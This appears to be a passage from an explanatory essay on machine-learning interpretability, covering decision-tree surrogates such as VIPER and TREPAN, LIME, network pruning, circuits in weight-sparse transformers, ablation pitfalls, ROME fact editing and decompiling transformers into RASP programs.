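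On the Atari version of Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and end points together) to win every point, as the network did, while DAGGER needed 7,967. To score one point short of perfect, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459.

The Pong network took the screen's pixels as input, while the tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. Both play perfectly, but the tree doesn't do the same calculation as the network.

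### Proofs about the tree

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because programs can prove things about them. One of their tests used a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the bottom. Neither the network nor a 31-node tree lost in trials. But trials can cover only some of the possible starting positions, so the researchers set out to prove that the tree never loses.

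The proof covers a ball that starts in the top half of the screen, moving down. If the paddle always returns it to the top half within 40 steps, the same argument applies again, and the game never ends. Both the ball's movement and the tree's choices follow linear formulas within each region of the game, so a standard logic program can check every starting position at once.

The program found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The researchers traced this to a region where the tree selected a plainly bad action, and they added a question at the top of the tree so that it selects a safer action there. The program then proved that the corrected tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

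The original network did not lose from that position. Anyone who had read the tree as an explanation of the network would have wrongly concluded that it did. The proof guarantees safe play only when the tree is playing, and Bastani and colleagues say they can't know whether the network loses from some other position.

A tree that a program can check easily may still be hard for people to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees are not simulatable in Lipton's sense. The perfect Pong tree contains 384 questions, though no single move takes more than 16 of them. A tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still earned about 4 per cent less reward than the network it imitated, but a single question was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision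 Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, so some of the bulk is avoidable. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together.

### LIME and single decisions

A surrogate for a whole network has to be right everywhere, which a small model rarely manages. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a model around one decision at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case x as the simple model g that minimises

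L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The black box is f. The penalty Ω(g) keeps g simple, and in practice it is a fixed limit on the number of features. The first term is the error of g near x:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Each z is a variation on x, such as the same message with some words removed. The weight π(z) shrinks as z becomes less like x.

Suppose a classifier gives a 90 per cent probability that an email comes from a discussion group on atheism rather than one on Christianity. The email contains "Posting" and "prayer", and LIME may use only one of these words in its explanation. The figures are invented.

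| Version of the email | Classifier's probability of atheism | Weight | Best prediction using only "Posting" | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.0004 |
| Without "prayer" | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.0008 |
| Without "Posting" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0013 |
| Neither word | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

The best model that uses only "Posting" predicts 0.92 when the word is there and 0.25 when it isn't, with a total error of about 0.005. The best model that uses only "prayer" has an error of about 0.225. LIME would therefore report that "Posting" raised the probability by 0.67. With more words, LIME tests a random sample of versions, because even 20 words give over a million.

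"Posting" is a real example from the paper. The word appears in email headers and has nothing to do with religion, but 99 per cent of the training messages that contained it came from the atheism group. The classifier scored 94 per cent on test messages from the same collection but 57 per cent on web pages about the two subjects. A second classifier, trained without many of these accidental clues, scored 89 per cent on the test messages and 69 per cent on the web pages. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the test messages would have picked the worse classifier. Most online workers who saw explanations of a few decisions by each classifier picked the better one.

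Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. They ran it on small models that used at most ten words per decision, so they knew which words it should find. LIME recovered over 90 per cent of them. This is better evidence of faithfulness than matching outputs. But these models were already simple, and LIME may do worse on the networks people need it for.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

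Zerilli's example of a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow comes from the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

They then showed ten of its decisions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier was right about eight of the photographs and wrong about two, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, then answered them again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which left only the most influential patches visible.

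| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially after being asked how the classifier worked. Reliance on snow is also a fault that patches of a picture can show. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME could not explain a model that labels photographs as "retro" because of their brownish tint, since removing patches doesn't remove a tint that covers the whole picture.

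### Where local explanations go wrong

LIME's linear models fail where the black box isn't close to linear, even near the case being explained. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) found that, in a project on energy systems, LIME gave very consistent explanations for fault-detection models, whose behaviour was nearly linear. In the same project, it worked poorly for a neural network that predicted energy use, because building type affected the predictions in a very non-linear way.

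*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with an example about telling insects and spiders apart. Someone who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee will still think so if it has three wings, because it has probably lost one. If it has two, it may be a fly. A spider has eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "number of wings" can describe this reasoning, because the effect of a wing depends on how many other wings and how many legs there are.

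Changing the size of the neighbourhood can reverse an explanation. Suppose a model predicts a 50 per cent risk of default for people aged 20, 30 per cent at 35, 34 per cent at 45 and 20 per cent at 60. For a 40-year-old applicant, a line fitted to ages 35 to 45 shows risk rising with age, and a line fitted to the whole range shows it falling. Each line describes the model correctly over its own range, but the applicant will probably see only one.

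Random sampling also means that two runs on the same case can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in how LIME fits its models. Some newer versions try to reduce this uncertainty. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with a kind of tree, and measures stability between runs and smoothness between similar cases as well as fidelity. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, thinks local methods are unstable enough that people should at least combine them with surrogates for the whole model. People can also deliberately build a model that misleads LIME and similar methods.

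### An imperfect copy

Rudin objects that an imperfect copy is sometimes wrong about the original. Someone explaining a particular decision can partly address this by running both models and discarding the explanation when their outputs differ. Some remaining explanations may still give the wrong reason, and comparing outputs won't identify them.

One reply is that explanations don't have to be exact. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that a practical explanation must be relevant to the question and help the listener act in a more informed way, but need only approximate the truth. Páez similarly argues that in science, highly simplified "toy models" help people understand things even though the models describe them inaccurately. On this view, a surrogate is good if it helps people use the original model successfully.

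This is a reasonable standard, but surrogates don't automatically meet it. A loan applicant can still use a rule that sets the income threshold a few hundred pounds too high. But if the bank's model depends on savings rather than income, the applicant may get a better-paid job and still be refused. The surrogate was accurate while income and savings rose together, but the applicant has raised one without the other. An explanation that people will use to change their circumstances therefore needs to identify the right features, and fidelity on past cases doesn't establish that it does.

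The evidence Páez cites is also mixed. In one study, people used a small decision tree extracted from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. They answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a rule list, which shows they could read it, but the tree was less accurate than the forest. Another of Páez's examples is a checklist for deciding which defendants to release before trial. It used only age and previous failures to appear in court, and did as well as random forests with 64 features. But its designers seem to have fitted it to court records instead of a black box's outputs. If so, it isn't a surrogate, and it supports Rudin's case for models that are simple from the start.

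Mittelstadt and colleagues take a position between these. They compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which engineers use safely because they know it fails at very high precision and at very large or small scales. An expert who knows where a surrogate stops working can use it to answer "what if" questions, but a layperson without that knowledge may be misled. They complain that researchers mostly neglect to test where their surrogates work.

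Another reply is that there may be no alternative. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that simple models can't adequately handle many interesting real problems, and cites the view that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Someone who accepts this still needs some way to examine the opaque model. This is a good argument for using surrogates to identify possible problems to check, as in the snow example, but a weaker one for giving them to patients as the reason for a decision.

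### Surrogates as working models

Rudin's objection no longer applies if the surrogate replaces the network. The tree is then its own explanation, and people need to check only its accuracy, not its fidelity to the network. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* applied TREPAN to a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree was as accurate as the network, so a trader could have used the tree instead. On Craven and Shavlik's four tasks, replacing the network with the tree would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 points.

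Training a network first is still worthwhile if it leads to a better tree. In the pole-balancing task, Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with a method that trains a tree without copying a finished network. After 200,000 attempts, that method scored about 104 points out of 200, while VIPER's tree scored all 200. Bastani and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that networks often do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent things simpler models can't. If so, a small model may be able to do the job even when training on the data alone would not find it.

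This use of surrogates is close to what Rudin recommends, because a readable model makes the decisions. It also lets people correct mistakes directly, as Bastani and colleagues did by adding one question to their Pong decision tree.

### Rule extraction since TREPAN and surrogates for language models

TREPAN is one of many methods for extracting readable rules from trained models. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) reviews 132 of them. Nearly half are *pedagogical*, which means that, like TREPAN, they use only the model's outputs. The others are *decompositional*, which means they inspect the model's internal parts. Ciatto and colleagues expect pedagogical methods to perform somewhat worse because they have less information, but these methods work on any kind of model.

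Most of the methods date from the 1990s to the 2010s, and interest revived in the 2020s. Most produce rule lists, and most work on tables of data. Ciatto and colleagues found working software for only 27 of the 132 methods, and just 10 of those were reusable libraries, so a company that wants to extract rules from its own model has far fewer options than the number of published methods suggests. They also found no methods designed for reinforcement learning, although VIPER is one. They may have missed it because its creators call the task "policy extraction". They warn that their searches could have missed some work because terminology has changed.

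Ciatto and colleagues also propose correcting the original model instead of replacing it. Engineers would extract rules from a network, fix any errors in them, and use other methods to train the corrected rules back into the network. They could then extract the rules again to see whether the correction had worked, though this check would be only as reliable as the extraction.

Researchers have begun to fit surrogates to language models that do one narrow task. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) introduces TREPAC, a relative of TREPAN, and uses it to study gender bias in models based on BERT, an early language model from Google. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC guarantee might be that, with at least 95 per cent probability, the tree disagrees with the model on no more than 5 per cent of inputs from the same source. TREPAC uses PAC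 theory to calculate how many examples it needs. This makes the fidelity figure more reliable, but it still measures only how often the tree's outputs match the model's.

*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) fitted surrogates to DeBERTa, a language model trained to grade essays. The surrogates predicted its grades from measurable features of the writing. The paper measured their fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the model's grades that a surrogate reproduces, and required good fidelity before interpreting a surrogate. Small weighted sums, which a teacher could read, reached only moderate values. A random forest reached 0.81 to 0.95, but it needs an explanation itself. It also left 5 to 19 per cent of the variation unexplained, so it might not help a student who wants to understand an unexpected grade.

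## Cutting a network down until its rules show

The surrogates for DeBERTa reproduce its grades without using anything inside it. Researchers can instead remove as many parts of the network as possible while it still does the task, and then read a rule from what is left. Removing parts changes the network, so researchers have to check that the remaining parts work as they did before.

### NeuroRule

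Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, did this with networks small enough to draw on a page. In one test they generated 1,000 imaginary people with nine attributes each, such as age, salary and make of car. A hidden rule put a person in Group A if they were:

- under 40 and earned 50,000 to 100,000;
- 40 to 59 and earned 75,000 to 125,000; or
- 60 or over and earned 25,000 to 75,000.

Everyone else was in Group B. The network received only the attributes and the group labels, and the researchers tried to recover the rule from it in three stages.

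1. They trained the network with a penalty on its weights, so that weights it hardly needed shrank towards zero.
2. They removed the links with the smallest weights, retrained the network, and repeated this for as long as its accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. This cut 386 links to 17 and left three units between the inputs and the outputs.
3. They read the rules. Each of the three units could output any value in a continuous range, so the researchers grouped the values into clusters: three for one unit, two for another and three for the last. That leaves 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, few enough to list the network's answer for each. They then worked out which attributes produced the combinations that led to Group A.

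The result was four if-then rules and a default, which together state the hidden rule. One of the four is redundant, because another rule covers everyone it applies to. C4.5, the standard tree-learning program that Craven and Shavlik also used, produced 18 rules from the same data.

This method works best when the hidden rule is short, as it was here. On a harder rule that also involved education, one of the extracted rules was wrong about roughly a fifth of the people it put in Group A. Across eight such tests, the pruned networks did better than C4.5 on new data in three and worse in four.

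Lu and colleagues retrained the network after each round of pruning, so their rules describe the final small network and may not describe the one they started with. This didn't matter for their purpose of finding rules in a database, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know how the original network worked.

### Training with most weights at zero

Language models are far too big for anyone to list their combinations. Each neuron in an ordinary (*dense*) model connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to have many unrelated roles. One suspected cause is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid these problems by training transformers with very few connections from the start.

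They built their models at OpenAI and trained them to predict the next *token* (a word or a fragment of text) in Python code. After every training step, the program keeps only the largest weights, ignoring sign, in each layer's weight tables and sets the rest to zero. If a table held 0.90, −0.40, 0.05 and 0.02 and the program kept half, 0.90 and −0.40 would remain. The next step still adjusts the zeroed weights, so one can return if it becomes larger than a weight that was kept. The program gradually reduces the share of weights it keeps during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.

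To find the part of the model that does a particular job, the researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program learns an on-off switch for every *node*, which is a neuron or one of the channels that carry information between layers. Switching a node off fixes its output at its average over the training data (*mean ablation*). The program searches for the fewest nodes that keep the error below a fixed level, roughly equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 86 per cent. Unlike NeuroRule, it doesn't retrain the remaining weights, but it does rescale the final output.

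### The circuit that closes a string

Python accepts both `'hello'` and `"hello"`, but the opening and closing marks have to match. In this task, the model receives an opening token that combines a bracket with a quotation mark, either `("` or `('`, and has to choose between `")` and `')` at the end. The circuit does this in two steps.

In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening token. One, a *quote detector*, is positive for both single and double quotation marks. The other, a *quote classifier*, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

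The second step uses *attention*, the operation by which a transformer moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. An attention head scores each earlier token, turns the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent, and uses those shares as weights to average a value stored at each token. Here the detector supplies the score and the classifier supplies the value. The figures below are invented for illustration and use the text `print("hello world`.

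| Token | Score from the detector | Share of attention | Value from the classifier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |
| `("` | 5 | 98.0% | +2 | +1.96 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |
| `world` | 0 | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |

The total is positive, so the model writes `")`. If the string had opened with a single mark, the value would have been −2 and the model would have written `')`. In plain words, the rule is to find the opening mark and write the closing mark of the same kind. As pseudocode:

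```
for each token so far:
    detector = 1 if the token is (" or (', otherwise 0
    kind     = +1 if the token is (", -1 if it is (', otherwise 0
signal = average of kind over the tokens where detector is 1
if signal > 0: write ")
otherwise:     write ')
```

The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, so it is simulatable even though the model around it is not. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues therefore hope someone could find a circuit like this by following connections, without knowing the task in advance.

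### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 (the figures are again invented). After ten tokens, a list inside another list has two open brackets and an average of 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. A simple list has one open bracket and an average of 0.1, so the model writes one. Anyone who knows this can predict two kinds of mistake. If the nested list runs to 20 tokens, the average falls to 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1, so we can expect the model to write only one closing bracket. If a comment before a simple list contains a stray open bracket, the average rises to 0.2, so we can expect the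 model to write two.

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes. The long lists caused errors in the full model as well as the pruned circuit, and also in dense models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers used the circuit to predict how the whole model would fail on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was harder to explain completely. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, and the researchers had picked all three because they looked simple.

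### Smaller circuits and slower models

Across the 20 tasks, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model that predicted text equally well. Setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and the model more capable. But the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny for a language model.

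Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for such blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the units that handle everything else can do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it, so they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

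They therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* at each layer that translate the internal activity of one into that of the other. Then they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, set the sparse model's quote classifier to "single", and sent that change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

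This shows that the dense model uses the information that the bridge altered, but not that it calculates its answer with the same two neurons and one attention head. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a reason for caution. After making the attention in an already trained model sparse, it finds that the important connections overlap only a little with those in the original, though more than chance would produce. The paper expects this, since the aim is to reorganise the calculation into something simpler, but someone who wants to know how the original model worked would then be studying a different one.

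Dense models may also be easier to read than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of a model's ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. If so, researchers can trace some behaviour in existing models without training a replacement or relying on an autoencoder's approximation.

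### Two ablation tests and how they mislead

Researchers usually test a circuit in two ways, both described by Kadem and Zheng. They check whether the network keeps the behaviour when only the circuit is left, and whether it loses the behaviour when the circuit is removed. The circuits of Gao and colleagues passed both tests, but either test can give the wrong answer.

Suppose a network chooses between "him" and "her" by adding up the outputs of three parts. It writes "him" if the total is positive and "her" if it is negative.

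| | Male name | Female name |
|---|---|---|
| Part P | +3 | −3 |
| Part S | +1 | −1 |
| Part T | −1 | +1 |
| All three parts | +3 | −3 |
| Only S | +1 | −1 |
| All except S | +2 | −2 |

Keeping only S preserves every answer, so S passes the first test. In the full network, however, T always cancels S, and P determines the answer. Removing S exposes the first test's error, because the network still gets every answer right without S.

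The weakness that Kadem and Zheng point out in the removal test comes from backups. Suppose a fourth part outputs nothing while P is working, but produces the same +3 and −3 whenever P is not. Removing P then doesn't change the network's output, even though P normally produces those values.

Real networks have backups of this kind. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, can complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally copy the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that when researchers remove these heads, other heads take over, and the model keeps most of its preference for the right name. The backup heads contribute more as more of the main heads are removed. When the researchers also stopped the backup heads from responding, the model no longer compensated for the missing heads.

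Researchers can check for a backup circuit by removing the circuit they found and searching again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models. The best replacement circuit recovered less than 0.1% of the behaviour, so a compact backup is unlikely, though the search could miss one spread thinly over many connections.

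### Circuits that the network may not use

The keep-only test is the more worrying of the two for weight-sparse models, because the pruning program searches for circuits that pass it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again mostly had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked readable. Drori then tested whether the full models worked the same way as their circuits.

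In one experiment, Drori used the pruning program to look for a circuit that follows a sentence about a male name with "is" and one about a female name with "when", which no sensible model of English does. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, so finding a circuit that performs a task doesn't prove that the model had been performing it. A genuine ability does leave a smaller circuit, though, since the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes.

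Another experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". At least two rules give the right answer.

| Sentence | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Leo was at the store, Mia urged | him | him |
| Leo was at the store, Samuel urged | him | her |

Drori pruned using only sentences that paired a man with a woman, where the rules agree. The full model also did well on sentences with two men or two women, giving the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs produced circuits that reached the target accuracy. Many of these circuits were almost always wrong on the sentences with two men or two women, so a researcher who ran the program only once could easily have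 published the wrong rule.

Some nodes also changed their role. In one circuit, a node detected questions after pruning, but in the full model its activity didn't distinguish questions from statements. Such problems arise partly because a transformer rescales its internal signals before the final step. With most of the network switched off, the rescaling can amplify a faint leftover signal into a confident answer. When Drori kept the scale at its original level, the circuits became much larger.

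These results don't carry over directly to OpenAI's circuits. Drori mostly set ablated nodes to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would have had about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit has further support because it predicted mistakes that the full model made, and the pruning program could not have produced those mistakes.

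Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter one called *causal scrubbing*. In that test, researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant node's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. They also swap any two values that the explanation treats as equivalent. The behaviour should survive both changes. A commenter on Drori's post suggests ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the other nodes instead of all of them at once. In the example with three parts, if P were removed but T kept, S and T would cancel out, and the claim that S produces the behaviour would fail.

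### Editing a fact to test an explanation

If researchers know where a network stores a fact, they should be able to change the fact there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this idea to correct models and to check their account of how models remember facts.

They located facts by *causal tracing*. A model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" might give "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. If researchers add random noise to the words "Space Needle", the probability drops to 0.001. They then run the noisy version again, but restore the activity of a few neighbouring layers to what it was in the clean run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

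tracing effect = (restored − noisy) ÷ (original − noisy)

If restoring those layers raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461 ÷ 0.922 = 0.5. A large effect suggests that the restored layers carry the fact.

Their editing method, ROME, treats the weights of one layer as a lookup table in which the pattern for a subject retrieves facts about it. It changes the table slightly so that the Space Needle's pattern retrieves, say, "Paris". A good edit also has to work when someone rewords the question, and must not change the model's answers about other Seattle landmarks. Ordinary retraining of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, changed the target fact every time but also spoiled nearly 90 per cent of the answers about similar subjects.

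ROME worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject's name, where tracing had also found the strongest effects on average. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where models store facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing results for 652 individual facts in GPT-J, editing each fact at several layers. Edits did not work best at the layers where the fact had a strong tracing effect, although the storage account implies they should. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there.

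ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Although this left much of the variation unexplained, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

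They suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Locating a fact and finding the best place to change it are then separate questions. This weakens editing as a test of understanding, because a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer but doesn't show that the model had stored the fact there.

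### Later work on locating facts

Recent studies mostly support Hase and colleagues, but the result varies between models. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that confirms their result on other models, and chooses layers by calculating how strongly the old and new facts depend on each layer's weights. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation across layers between tracing and editing results was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other.

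The location also depends on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of". With two other wordings, the trace pointed to layers 12 and 20. General rules seem to be spread across more layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in GPT-J, the strongest effects for formulas and descriptions of rules were in layers 2 to 4, while those for particular instances were in layers 13 to 15. Its method therefore edits both groups.

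The best evidence that locating a mechanism can help comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), which compared edits to the parts of a model that look up a fact with edits to the parts that later turn it into an answer. Edits to the lookup parts lasted better. Rewording the question was less likely to bring back the old answer, and the models relearned it more slowly or not at all. Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether an edit changed the answer, which is easy to do by editing many different parts of a model. Removing the old fact seems to be harder, and knowing how the model retrieves it does help with that.

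### Turning a network into a program

A circuit usually describes what a network does on one kind of sentence of a fixed length, while a program would cover inputs of any length. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to extract such programs from small transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose basic operations correspond to what a transformer's layers do, such as selecting earlier tokens and averaging over them.

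Their method first translates the whole network into a version of RASP. The translation is exact as long as the network's internal rescaling can be replaced with a fixed operation, but the program is usually far too long to read. A four-layer network that finds the most common character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes every line it can without changing the network's answers much, and replaces learned tables of numbers with simple named operations where possible. Three lines were left, and they amount to this:

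```
count how often each character has appeared
score each character by its count
write the character with the highest score
```

The program for a one-layer network on the same task started at 56 lines and was also reduced to three. For sorting a list of numbers, the extracted program repeatedly picks the smallest number that is larger than the last one it picked.

The method usually worked when a network had learned a rule that held for inputs longer than those it was trained on. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Networks handled the longer inputs on eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, and the method produced short programs for all eight. On a second set of tasks, recognising valid strings of symbols, it succeeded for nine of the 14 networks that handled longer inputs. It failed for every network that didn't handle them,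 probably because those networks had learned a collection of shortcuts that no short program describes.

An extraction counts as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. That figure alone only measures fidelity, but the evidence is stronger than for a surrogate such as a TREPAN tree because the program comes from the network's own operations. This pruning also has less room to build an ability the network didn't have than the pruning Drori criticised, because its target is the network's outputs rather than the correct answers.

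Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied. The model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. One extracted program copies text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and writing the token that followed it. Researchers had already found attention heads that do this in real language models.

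### Language models that interpret single weights

Even a sparse model has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, too many to inspect by hand. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to inspect them. Their program sets each weight to zero in turn and records where the network's predictions change most. Gemini reads those passages and writes short Python functions meant to describe when the weight matters, such as when the current word is a verb of speech.

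The program then tests each description both where it applies and where it doesn't. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the network's error by 0.010. Restoring it only where the description applies leaves the error 0.002 too high, so this recovers 80 per cent of the effect. Restoring it only where the description doesn't apply leaves the error 0.009 too high, so this recovers 10 per cent. The score is the lower of 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.80, above the pass mark of 0.75. A description also fails if it applies to more than half of the text, because the description "always" would otherwise pass by recovering the whole effect.

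On new text, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had descriptions that reliably passed, compared with 9.6 per cent in another sparse model and 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Sparse training therefore makes single weights much easier to interpret, but most of them still have no short description. Even a description that passes covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

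Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much of a frontier model's behaviour methods like these can explain. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that much of the calculation in its small sparse models remains unexplained. When Leo Gao announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach could scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

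Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model only on prompts that matter for safety, such as those involving deception, rather than trying to explain everything a frontier model does. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.
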